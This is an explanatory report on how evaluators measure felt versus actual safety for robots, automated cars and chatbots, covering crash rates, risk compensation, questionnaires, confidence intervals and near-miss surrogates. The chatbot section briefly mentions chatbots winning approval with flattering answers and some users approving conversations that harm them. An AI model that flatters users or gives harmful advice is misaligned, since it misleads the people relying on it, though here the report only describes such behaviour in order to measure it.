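# Felt safety and actual safety in evaluations of interactive AI systems

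## What felt safety and actual safety are, and why they can differ

In spring 2026, 9% of Los Angeles County residents rated driverless cars safe or very safe from accidents and injuries, the lowest share for any form of transport in the USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.16 crashes per million miles on Los Angeles surface streets in 2023 and 2024, compared with 4.01 for human drivers. Both figures exclude crashes too minor to report to the police.

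Felt safety, which papers often call perceived safety, is a person's own sense of how safe they are while using or being near a system. Actual safety is how rarely a system harms people or exposes them to hazards, measured without asking them how they feel. Anyone who evaluates robots, automated cars or chatbots needs to measure both.

On an office staircase, felt safety is how secure or nervous about slipping people say they feel when walking down. A hazard is a condition that can cause harm, such as a worn step. Exposure is the amount of use over which harm could occur, here the number of descents. The incident rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, such as three falls in 100,000 descents. The staircase is actually safer when this rate is lower and people encounter fewer worn steps, regardless of how safe they feel.

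Leaving out exposure can badly distort a comparison. In a five-year study of pedestrian crossings by Herms (1972), drivers hit nearly six times as many people at 400 painted crosswalks (177) as at 400 unpainted ones (31). But more people used the painted crosswalks, and the rate per pedestrian was only about twice as high, as Evans (1991) recounts in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*. Small counts are a separate worry, as with Waymo's Los Angeles rate, which is based on six crashes in about five million miles. Interpreting a rate also requires a benchmark. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating human drivers does not in itself make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

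### Four combinations

Schneier (2008), in *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, pointed out that people can feel secure when they are not, and be secure without feeling it, but he thought the feeling usually matches the reality. People use a system that feels safe and is safe, and little goes wrong. They rightly avoid one that feels unsafe and is unsafe, like a wobbling ladder.

Even when people fear a real danger, the amount of fear can be wrong. First-generation airbags inflated so hard that they killed some people in low-speed crashes, most often children and small adults. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin judges that the public was right about this danger but wrong about its magnitude. Calibration is the degree to which the risk people expect matches how often harm occurs.

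When a system feels safe but is not, people take less care. Evans suspects that this happened at the painted crosswalks, where pedestrians felt more secure than drivers' behaviour justified. He infers this from collision counts, not from pedestrians' reports. Cars that steer and brake themselves but need a watchful driver carry a similar danger. Supervising them is monotonous, attention flags, and many drivers trust the technology too much, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance justifies.

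When a system is safe but feels unsafe, people may refuse it and take something worse. Schneier's example is the traveller who fears flying and drives instead. People who cannot refuse the system can also be harmed. Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, note that the stress of working continually beside a robot that feels dangerous can damage health, though less visibly than a collision would. Remedies for either error can worsen the other. A reassuring display might win over the nervous traveller, but it would make the complacent driver more complacent.

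### Why the two come apart

Serious harm is usually too rare for one person to learn from. Someone who rides ten miles a week would wait on average about 480 years for a crash at the rate for human drivers in Los Angeles, and about 1,660 years at Waymo's rate, so no passenger could notice the difference from their own rides. Schneier argues that feeling and reality converge when people have enough good and bad examples to draw on and emotion doesn't interfere too much. A town can check whether a new burglar alarm works by watching its crime rate, but it can't check an antiterrorism system this way if no attacks came before or after it. People can even draw the wrong lesson from uneventful use. *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage* explains that young drivers who speed without crashing or being fined may conclude that speeding is acceptable.

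When people lack direct evidence of safety, they go by what they can see. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, describes what Thomas Lee of Press Ganey, a company that surveys patients for thousands of hospitals, found in patients' written comments. Clinical errors rarely destroyed trust, but a used bandage on the floor or what looked like a bloodstain on a doctor's scrubs did. Patients can't observe the quality of their own surgery, so they rely on signs like these. Slotkin says that care quality and patient experience are correlated but distinct, so the signs are informative but unreliable. A safety cue is a feature that changes how safe a system seems, whether or not it changes the hazard. Because customers rely on such cues, a company can make them feel safer either by making them safer and hoping they notice, or by not making them safer and hoping they don't notice, as Schneier observes.

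Some harm appears after a person has judged how safe they feel. A loud workshop may feel safe on the day but leave a worker with some hearing loss ten years later. Other harm affects someone else. For example, a passenger can truthfully report a calm ride in a car that frightened or injured a cyclist. People can also be harmed without noticing. The clearest example is picking up a false belief from a chatbot, because a false belief feels the same as a true one to the person who holds it.

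### Risk compensation

Feeling safe can also change what people do, and so change the risk. Gibson and Crooks wrote in the 1930s, in a passage that Evans quotes, that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers learn the shorter stopping distance and keep the same relative margin as before. Smeed replied to arguments of this kind in 1949. He expected drivers to offset some of any safety improvement nearly always, but saw no reason why they should offset exactly all of it.

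The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea rigorous in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), which found the evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after the United States began regulating car safety. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) sets out his framework, in which drivers weigh the benefits of speed, close following and taking chances at junctions against the probability of injury. An airbag makes hard driving more attractive because it lowers the driver's risk of injury at any given level of it. Drivers can keep all of the added safety, give it all up for faster trips, or do some of each. They could even end up less safe than before. Theory alone cannot determine which of these happens, so the question has to be answered with evidence.

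Evans writes the result as one equation:

ΔS(actual) = (1 + f) × ΔS(engineering)

Here ΔS(engineering) is the reduction in harm that engineers expect if people behave as before, ΔS(actual) is the reduction that occurs, and f is the behavioural response. Suppose a new guardrail is expected to cut the deaths of drivers who hit it by 10%. If f is 0, deaths fall by 10%. At −0.5 they fall by 5%, at −1 they do not change, and below −1 they rise. A positive f means people have become more careful.

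Evans found cases all along this scale. He puts compulsory seat belts between −0.1 and 0.2, which means almost no compensation. In a test with real cars on private roads, drivers whose cars accelerated better had an extra 0.50 seconds of margin when crossing in front of oncoming traffic, and used up 0.37 of it by accepting shorter gaps. Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. With the brakes, some kinds of crash became rarer and others more common, and the total did not change. Since the extra crashes were milder than the ones avoided, Evans still counts the brakes as a gain, but a smaller one than engineers expected. The painted crosswalks fall below −1.

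Researchers still disagree about how large the effect typically is. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) summarises Peltzman as concluding that the lives regulation saved inside cars were offset by more deaths among people outside them, then disputes that conclusion. On Peltzman's account, drivers who felt protected would have passed the harm on to pedestrians. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the safety gains from engineering far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

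Winston and colleagues reached a conclusion closer to Peltzman's. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. About 270 of them switched to a car with an airbag, and a similar number switched to one with anti-lock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sample contained only 32 accidents with a possible or evident injury, too few to distinguish full compensation from a modest benefit, and the researchers had no record of how fast anyone drove.

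Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis makes the more extreme claim that compensation is always complete, because people adjust their behavior to keep risk at a target level, much as a thermostat maintains a temperature. The case for the theory in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, draws on countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell while drivers were wary, but the improvement faded once they saw that the danger was smaller than they had thought. This shows that drivers respond to perceived risk, but not that they restore a fixed level of risk. The long-term record is hard to reconcile with a fixed level. Evans notes that American deaths per mile were about ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and most of the values of f he collected are not −1.

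Research on face masks shows the difference between felt and actual safety most clearly, because *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) examined both perceived risk and behaviour. In more than 4,500 street encounters in Paris, pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer to a stranger who wore a mask. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, the distance shrank by 12 to 18%, and it shrank most for those who thought the mask reduced their risk of infection most. Participants whose estimate of the risk did not change came no closer. In a contagion model based on these distances, the closer contact never cancelled the mask's protection, even under assumptions chosen to favour that outcome. The study did not count actual infections, but its results are consistent with people offsetting part of the mask's protection because they perceive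 less risk.

The argument about cars continues. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) argues that most car-safety studies could not detect compensation even if it existed. Police crash files leave out trips without crashes, and drivers in a simulator risk nothing. If this is right, some of the reassuring estimates are less reliable than they look, and so is any single figure for f.

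There is more agreement about when to expect compensation. Evans knew of no case in which road users responded measurably to a safety change they could not perceive. According to *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence*, better brakes encourage faster driving but shatterproof windscreens do not. A safety cue may affect behaviour even when it offers no protection. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) fixed an eye tracker to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and the people in helmets took more risks in a laboratory task where a helmet could not help them. That task is quite different from behaviour on a road. Still, a bench test can only provide the engineering term in Evans's equation, so evaluating a feature that users notice also requires observing them as they use it.

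### Trust, comfort, satisfaction and the right hazard

In many studies that appear to be about felt safety, researchers asked participants about something else. Rubagotti and colleagues reviewed 114 papers on people near robots, drones and automated cars and found no settled terminology. "Comfort" was the most common term, and a widely used definition of perceived safety includes the user's comfort.

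A taxi ride illustrates how felt safety differs from comfort, trust and satisfaction. A passenger feels safe if she does not expect to be hurt. Her comfort also depends on the seat, the noise and whether the driver's manner is socially acceptable. Trust concerns her willingness to rely on the driver when the outcome is uncertain, and she may trust him in some respects but not others. Rubagotti and colleagues separate trust that a robot will do no harm from trust that it will finish its task. Satisfaction is her judgment of the whole trip, including the fare. Stress, fear, anxiety and surprise can all signal a lack of felt safety, but they can also have other causes, such as being late for a flight.

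The difference has practical consequences. In 1974 American regulators required a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their belts. Slotkin reports that the device worked, but drivers found it patronising and prone to glitches, and Congress outlawed it within a year. Dissatisfaction was enough to end the use of a safety device, whether or not anyone felt endangered by it, so an evaluator who had asked only about felt safety would have missed the problem. This report uses "perception score" for any number built from users' reports, and states what each study asked.

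Actual safety has to be just as specific, because a system can be safe against one hazard and unsafe against another. Airbags that protected adults in fast crashes could kill children in slow ones. When New York began redesigning its intersections in 2014, total crashes and injuries initially rose while deaths fell, so whether the streets had become safer depended on which outcome was measured. Felt safety also varies by hazard. The Los Angeles residents who ranked driverless cars last for safety from accidents ranked them second, behind private cars, for safety from harassment or crime, with 23% calling them safe in that respect. A rider asked only "How safe did you feel?" may be thinking about not having to ride with an unfamiliar driver, in which case her answer can't be compared with a crash rate.

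## How to measure felt safety

Most researchers measure felt safety with an inexpensive questionnaire that people usually fill in after using the system. The most widely used one for robots is the perceived-safety part of the Godspeed series, a set of five questionnaires from 2009. It asks people to rate their emotional state on three five-point scales, from anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. Some respondents won't know that "quiescent" means still or at rest. The third scale also runs the opposite way from the others, so a perfectly calm person answers 5, 5 and 1, and a terrified one answers 1, 1 and 5. If an analyst forgets to reverse the last answer, these two people will average 3.67 and 2.33 instead of 5 and 1.

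None of the safety items in the Godspeed questionnaires mentions harm, so people who report feeling anxious may be anxious about something other than the robot. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an expert review of how the questionnaires were developed, gives them a score of 23%. Among other gaps, the developers reported no test of validity, which is whether the questions measure what they are supposed to measure.

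In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) built a newer questionnaire around danger because they think people rarely notice how safe they feel until they start to feel unsafe. It has twelve questions, each with six possible answers from "not at all" to "extremely". Some are about emotion ("How nervous did you feel?") and some are about alertness ("How vigilant were you?"). Others are about how threatening the robot seemed ("How menacing was the robot?") or about physical harm ("How likely was the robot to cause pain?"). The questions about physical harm are the most useful for calibration, since an evaluator can compare the answers with how often the robot hurts people.

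To test the scale, Molan and colleagues had 104 people watch three robot videos, rate each robot on both the new scale and Godspeed, and rank the robots by danger. The new scale predicted the rankings better than Godspeed did, and did so again when 124 other people ranked the robots by safety. These results show that the scale captures people's opinions well, but not that those opinions match how dangerous the robots actually are. The scale scores 100% in the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Danger Scale (PD)* (2025), though George Mason University hosts the database and two of the scale's developers work there.

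Scores on the new scale also depend partly on what people thought of robots beforehand. Their correlation with a measure of negative attitudes to robots ranged from 0.19 to 0.55 across the experiments. Comparing the same people's scores under different conditions is therefore more reliable than comparing two groups who may have had different attitudes from the start.

Answer options can also make scores hard to interpret. In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), a study of a medical evacuation robot, one question offered seven answers from "Unsafe" to "Overly Safe". If "Overly Safe" means too cautious, the best answer is below the top of the scale, and a higher average is not necessarily better.

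### When nobody reports fear

In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2026), 56 adults loaded boxes onto a virtual warehouse robot. Participants wore 3D glasses in a room with images projected on three walls and the floor. They walked to a shelf, picked up a virtual box, put it on the robot and walked back. Only nine had worked with robots before.

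The robot was 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres tall and moved at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second. The route to the shelf was either straight or curved around the end of a shelving unit. Everyone completed all 18 combinations in random order. After each one they rated their fear and surprise from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much"), and answered questions about trust and mental workload. The robot's height had no significant effect on fear or surprise. The average ratings by speed and route were:

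| Robot speed | Fear, straight path | Fear, curved path | Surprise, straight path | Surprise, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.32 |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.28 | 1.72 |

A robot's kinetic energy largely determines how hard it can hit someone, and it increases with the square of the robot's speed. Tripling a real robot's speed from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s therefore multiplied its kinetic energy by nine, but average fear on the straight path rose by about 0.01 of a point.

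One explanation is a floor effect, which occurs when nearly everyone gives the lowest possible answer, so the scale can't register differences among them. If every rating was a 1 or a 2, an average of 1.04 means 96% were 1s. Participants could have become somewhat more uneasy as the robot sped up, but not uneasy enough to choose 2. Haney and colleagues call this a ceiling effect because they count low fear as high perceived safety.

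The rival explanation is that the participants knew a virtual robot could not hurt them, so "never" was an accurate answer at every speed. If so, the scale worked and the hazard never changed. The results fit both explanations, so the study is poor evidence that people fail to notice the danger of a fast robot.

The results for the curved path show that the ratings could change at least a little. Haney and colleagues think participants felt less safe on this path because they could see less of the robot. Surprise rose more than fear, which suggests that some people were startled without believing they were in danger.

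Using a real robot only partly solves the problem, because researchers still have to protect their participants. Molan and colleagues had a four-legged robot walk towards 21 people and drop a screwdriver about a metre in front of them. Raising its walking speed from 0.5 to 2 m/s multiplied its kinetic energy by 16, but average perceived danger rose only from 2.09 to 2.37 out of 6. A low score was again mostly correct, because the robot had fail-safes, which the researchers had described to the participants, and could not travel far enough to reach the participants.

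Ranking avoids the floor effect in fear ratings, because someone who isn't afraid of either robot can still say which one seemed more dangerous. But a ranking doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter, so an evaluator needs ratings as well.

Measuring trust instead would have given different results. In the warehouse study, trust averaged above 90 out of 100, and on the curved path it was highest at the middle speed. Participants thought the robot was less reliable and consistent when it moved too slowly or too fast. A designer who used trust as a proxy for felt safety might speed up the slowest robot without making anyone less afraid.

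### Ratings during the interaction

A rating given at the end of a trial relies on memory and compresses several minutes into one answer. Researchers can instead ask about each part of the trial separately, as in *Integrating Perceptions*, or collect ratings during it. Rubagotti and colleagues describe two devices for collecting ratings during a trial, a handheld comfort slider and a modified joystick. These devices can show which moment felt unsafe, but they give people a second task. In an early study with a slider, researchers considered the data from only 7 of 28 people reliable.

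Sahin and Savur (2022), in *Evaluation of Human Perceived Safety during HRC Task*, compared ratings of felt safety given during and after the same trials. Twenty students assembled parts with a robot arm, rated how safe they felt on a tablet after each part, and gave another rating at the end. The average of the tablet ratings correlated at 0.69 with the final rating, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

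The two methods gave different results for speed. When the arm moved faster and nothing else changed, the final ratings fell but the taps showed no clear drop. When the arm was already following a jerky path, extra speed clearly lowered the taps, but the evidence for a drop in the final ratings was weaker. Some of these differences may be due to chance, given 20 people and many comparisons. The taps were also not quite live, because students entered them while the arm was putting the finished part down, after the closest contact had ended.

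### Body signals

Sensors can record heart rate, breathing, sweat on the skin, eye movements and the activity of the muscle that makes people frown. They work throughout the interaction without interrupting it, and people can't consciously control most of these signals, so politeness is less likely to distort the results. But the signals mainly measure arousal, which is how strong an emotion is, and are less useful for telling whether the emotion is pleasant. For example, a person's heart may race because of fear, excitement or physical effort.

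Rubagotti and colleagues note that muscle contractions disturb skin measurements, which makes these measurements hard to use when a person does physical work with a robot. Activity in the frowning muscle helps to distinguish bad emotions from good ones when people look at pictures, but it was useless for this in experiments with a moving robot arm.

In *Do you feel safe with your robot?* (2021), researchers had a robot behave in ways meant to make 27 young adults feel uncomfortable, distrustful, less safe or less in control. Body signals predicted the participants' safety ratings better than facial expressions did. But the ratings served as the correct answers, so a sensor trained this way learns to reproduce the questionnaire, including any errors in it, and can't provide an independent check.

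### Distance and other behaviour

People who feel unsafe tend to stay further away from a robot, and researchers can record this with cameras or motion trackers without asking them anything. Personality and the available space also affect distance. Rubagotti and colleagues report that extroverts tend to come closer to a robot arm.

The virtual warehouse experiment shows that distance can be a very misleading measure of felt safety. Participants' greatest distance from the robot averaged 2.43 metres at its slowest speed and 2.07 metres at its fastest, probably because they left the slowest robot behind, not because they feared it most. On the curved path, they took 5.3 seconds to load the box when the robot was slow and 2.75 seconds when it was fast, presumably because they had to wait for the slow robot to arrive.

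The distance people keep from a robot may also not match how safe they say it is. In *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of a four-legged robot, people who had met the robot in person rated its safety slightly lower than people who knew it only from videos (3.3 against 3.5). But the study found no evidence that the two groups left different safety margins when the robot came towards them head-on. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect behaviour, or the margin may have depended on something else, such as the width of the corridor.

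Someone who steps back from a robot shows unease and also makes a collision less likely. Evaluators who record distance should therefore treat it both as a sign of felt safety and as one of the conditions under which they measured actual safety.

### Bets

People may praise a robot to please the researcher who built it, but a bet discourages this because a polite answer can cost them money. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment in which 326 people watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants staked $2 of their $10 payment either on the robot's success or on a coin toss. Anyone who wants to keep the money should bet on the robot only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of succeeding.

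Participants also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted the rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, giving a score from −5 to 5. They compared the scores before and after the first video, which showed a success, one of five failures, or a failure followed by a success.

Fumbling the bottle lowered the score by 3.40 on average, and freezing lowered it by 2.46. Throwing away a stapler instead of the bottle lowered it by only 0.67. Throwing away a reusable thermos barely changed it, and 42% of those who saw this thought the robot had succeeded. The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak, since the effect narrowly missed the researchers' significance threshold after they corrected for running several tests. Confidence recovered quickly, and after two more videos, both of successes, 95% of all participants bet on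 the robot with a confidence of at least 3.

Participants bet money only on the choice between the robot and the coin, and that choice is a crude measure because someone 55% sure of the robot bets the same way as someone 99% sure. The rest of the score is self-reported. The bets also measured perceived reliability, which can differ from felt safety. In a pharmacy, a robot that smoothly throws away the wrong object may be more dangerous than one that freezes, yet freezing lowered the robot's score more.

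An evaluator could adapt the method by offering bets on whether the robot will touch someone or make an emergency stop. Replacing the coin with lotteries at several odds would show roughly how likely people think the event is. This can work for events that happen fairly often, but if the harm occurs once in a million uses, almost everyone will bet against it, however safe they feel.

### Chatbots: buttons and surveys

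Physical distance can't be used to measure how safe a chatbot user feels. Companies can easily collect thumbs-up ratings, but these record whether a user liked an answer just after reading it, not whether the user felt safe. Someone may give a thumbs-up because the answer was quick, friendly or flattering, and usually does so before finding out whether the advice was any good. Some users approve of conversations that harm them, as the section on chatbots that give personal advice describes.

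Pressing the button is also optional. If 1,000 conversations produce 20 ratings, of which 18 are positive, the approval rate is 90%, but it covers only the 20 conversations that users chose to rate.

A survey can ask about specific dangers. *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo et al., 2025) surveyed 123 people in the United States about risk, trust and fairness, which are related to felt safety but distinct from it. For risk, participants rated how likely a chatbot was to produce outputs such as threats, stereotypes or false information. For trust and fairness, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I believe that AI chatbots will act in my best interest" and "Outcomes generated by AI chatbots are fair".

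The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. If people who expect swearing also tend to expect threats, whatever they think about false information, then swearing and threats belong to one factor. The risk questions formed three factors: discrimination, offensive language, and unhelpful or false answers. The trust questions also formed three (benevolence, personal risk, and reliability), and the fairness questions formed two (the integrity of decisions, and politeness). On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated offensive language at 1.69 and unhelpful or false answers at 2.86. People evidently distinguish between kinds of risk, and a single "risk" score would not show this.

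The study does not settle whether risk, trust and fairness are separate perceptions. Tolsdorf and colleagues analysed each questionnaire on its own, so a question about trust could never end up in the same factor as a question about fairness. The correlations suggest a lot of overlap. Integrity, one of the two fairness factors, correlated at 0.75 with trust in the chatbot's benevolence but only at 0.55 with politeness, the other fairness factor. One of the trust factors consists of questions about possible bad consequences, which would fit just as well under risk.

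A proper test of whether felt safety, trust and fairness are distinct would analyze all the questions together, with more participants. *Do you feel safe with your robot?* found that felt safety with robots was similarly correlated with comfort, trust and a sense of control. Until someone shows that trust and fairness scores measure different things, an evaluator shouldn't count high scores on both as two independent positive results.

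### Checking an instrument

The most important check is whether the score changes when the hazard changes. A small pilot can compare two conditions that differ in a known way, such as a robot that passes close to people and one that keeps its distance. If almost everyone gives the same extreme answer to both, the evaluator needs a different question or a more realistic setting. The score may also change when only the robot's appearance does, so some experiments vary the hazard separately from safety cues such as appearance.

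Next, the evaluator can compare the score with behaviour. When the two disagree, behaviour is not always the better guide to how people feel. In the chatbot survey, 41% of the most sceptical group still used chatbots more than once a week. They may have needed the help or found the chatbot convenient, but an evaluator who judged their feelings by their usage would have counted them as satisfied.

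Missing responses can also bias a measure of felt safety. Violette and colleagues recruited 357 people, of whom 20 did not finish, and they removed 11 more whose answers appeared to come from a language model. These losses are small, but a company that surveys its current customers can miss far more people, because frightened customers leave. Suppose 200 people try a robotaxi and 60 are too scared to ride again. If the other 140 rate their safety at 4.5 out of 5 on average and the 60 would have averaged 2, the survey average is 4.5 when the true average is 3.75. Chatbot surveys carry the same risk, since frequent users are the easiest to reach and made up 75% of the most confident group in Tolsdorf and colleagues' sample.

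Finally, the question should name the hazard, as in "How likely was the robot to hit you?". One of the chatbot questions, for example, asks about real-world harm from incorrect information on topics such as medicine or law. But the factor it belongs to also includes a question about chatbots being less helpful in certain languages. An evaluator who wants to compare expected harm with the number of dangerous medical answers should use responses to the harm question alone, not the average for the whole factor.

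## How to measure actual safety

To measure actual safety, an evaluator counts harmful events and divides by exposure. This means deciding which harm to count, who might suffer it, how severe it must be, what unit of exposure to use and what to compare the result with. The evaluator should make these choices before seeing any results, because each can change the answer.

A system can have a lower overall rate of harm without being safer for every group of people. Teoh and colleagues calculated from company reports and police records that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. For crashes with cyclists, the rates were 0.06 for Waymo and 0.05 for human drivers. Waymo had only three of these crashes, too few to show whether its cars endanger cyclists more or less than human drivers do, even though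 its overall crash rate is lower.

The result depends just as much on how severe an event must be to count. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 159 of 736 reported crashes of automated cars were bad enough for a reasonable person to call the police, so counting every crash would have more than quadrupled the total. For robots, Rubagotti and colleagues cite a definition of safety that tolerates mild bruises in the worst case, while the ISO limits described below rule out even slight injuries. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three experts rated 267 chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and scores of 1 and 2 counted as inadequate. Counting 3 as inadequate too would have made the same chatbot look worse.

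The unit of exposure should match the people at risk. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes behind the 1.28 figure, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo's injury rate per vehicle mile is low partly because there were fewer people to injure. That rate is useful to a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but a passenger would want to know the rate per mile with someone on board. Waymo doesn't publish how many of its miles had passengers, so outsiders can't calculate that rate.

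Many crashes never reach a database. In 2019, Americans did not report over half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of those that caused injuries. A company that must report every minor bump will therefore look worse against human drivers than it should, unless the evaluator corrects for underreporting. The comparison group should also face the same hazards as the system being evaluated. Teoh and colleagues left out motorways, for example, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them.

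### Rates and their uncertainty

If n events occur over exposure E, the incident rate is n/E. When events are independent and their underlying rate is constant, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for the rate is:

lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2n) / 2E

upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2n + 2) / 2E

Here χ²(p; d) is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability p. Excel calculates it with CHISQ.INV(p, d). If n is 0, the lower limit is 0. Applying the formula to Waymo's crashes gives these intervals, with all rates per million miles:

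| Area | Crashes | Million miles | Waymo's rate | 95% interval | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.63 | 4.06 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 0.43 to 2.53 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 0.44 to 13.0 | 3.48 |

Waymo's six crashes in Los Angeles are enough to distinguish its crash rate there from the human rate. The two crashes in Austin are compatible with Waymo being either much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

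To compare two systems directly, an evaluator can divide one rate by the other. The approximate 95% limits are this ratio divided by and multiplied by exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)), where a and b are the two counts. With 64 crashes for Waymo and 900,509 for human drivers, the ratio of 0.32 has limits of 0.25 and 0.40. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller count.

These intervals account only for chance, not for unreported crashes or misjudged reports, and they are too narrow if one software fault causes several crashes. The rate may also change over time. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, so an average over the whole period may not describe the current cars.

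When no harm has occurred, the rule of three gives an upper limit. If each of n trials has a probability p of harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true probability is below about 3/n. (The chi-squared formula gives 3.7/n, because it leaves only 2.5% above the upper limit.)

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, so the upper limit on their fatal crash rate is 0.06 per million miles, compared with about 0.022 for human drivers. Waymo's record is therefore compatible with a rate anywhere from zero to nearly three times the human average. Similarly, if a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 300 test conversations, up to 1% of its answers to such questions could still be harmful. With a million similar conversations a day, that would be up to 10,000 harmful answers.

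Even frequent passengers can't tell a safe driver from an average one by experience. Someone who takes 1,000 rides of 5 miles each can expect 0.02 crashes at the human average of 4.06 per million miles. About 98% of such passengers would never have a crash with an average driver, and neither would about 96% with a driver twice as dangerous. By the rule of three, 1,000 uneventful rides rule out only rates above 600 crashes per million miles, about 150 times the human average.

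### Near misses between cars

Because serious harm is rare, evaluators often use a surrogate measure, a frequent event or quantity that they think predicts such harm. The best known for cars is time to collision. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines it as the time left before two road users collide if neither changes course or speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Post-encroachment time, a related measure for crossing paths, is the time between one road user leaving the crossing zone and the other arriving there.

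Near misses can be validated as a surrogate for crashes by checking whether places with more near misses also have more crashes. This check requires the crash data that the surrogate was meant to replace. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), the correlation also varies with the setting, the threshold and the study design. Researchers disagree on how short a time to collision is dangerous, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. Near misses are therefore better for ranking situations by severity than for predicting the number of crashes.

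Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, offers a way to predict crashes from near misses alone. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning* (2026), researchers fit a curve to the shortest times to collision and extend it to zero, where a near miss becomes a crash. They then scale the result up from the hours observed to a full year. If a near miss is any encounter with a time to collision below u seconds, the probability that it ends in a crash is:

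P(crash) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The data determine σ, which describes how spread out the near misses are, and ξ, which describes how quickly the curve falls towards zero. The prediction is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose a junction has 1,000 near misses a year, u is 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.3 seconds. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−u/σ) and gives about seven crashes a year. If ξ is −0.1 it gives one, and if ξ is −0.2 it gives none. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews work by Anis and colleagues, who used extreme value models to estimate crash risk from automated vehicles' sensor data in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Such estimates can be available long before enough crashes have occurred to measure the crash rate directly, but an evaluator should report how much they change under other plausible values of ξ.

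Some dangers never appear as near misses. A car following five metres behind another at the same speed has no finite time to collision, because the gap isn't closing, but it may crash if the car in front brakes. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that extreme value models can't include these situations, because they extrapolate only from conflicts that occurred.

A surrogate measure can also track the wrong kind of crash. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes involving Waymo's cars, the other vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. An evaluator who measured only the gap to the car in front would have missed the hazard in those 13. A car that braked harder to preserve that gap could score better while being hit from behind more often.

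### Distance and contact with robots

For a moving robot, one surrogate compares its distance from a person with the distance it needs to stop. *Integrating Perceptions* gives a formula for this:

score = (d − v²/2A − Dmin) / (Dmax − Dmin)

Here d is the distance to an approaching person, v is the closing speed and A is the robot's maximum braking. Dmin is the smallest allowable distance and Dmax is a distance considered safe. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. A robot two metres from a person, with a closing speed of 1 m/s and maximum braking of 1 m/s², needs half a metre to stop. With Dmin at 0.46 metres and Dmax at 3.7, it scores 0.32.

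The full formula raises the score to a power, ρ, which the researchers fitted to participants' safety ratings. An evaluator who wants to measure actual safety should leave ρ at 1, because fitting it makes the score partly a measure of perceived safety. Even then, the score's distances of 0.46 and 3.7 metres come from research on personal space, not from injury data, so the evaluator still needs to check the score against collisions.

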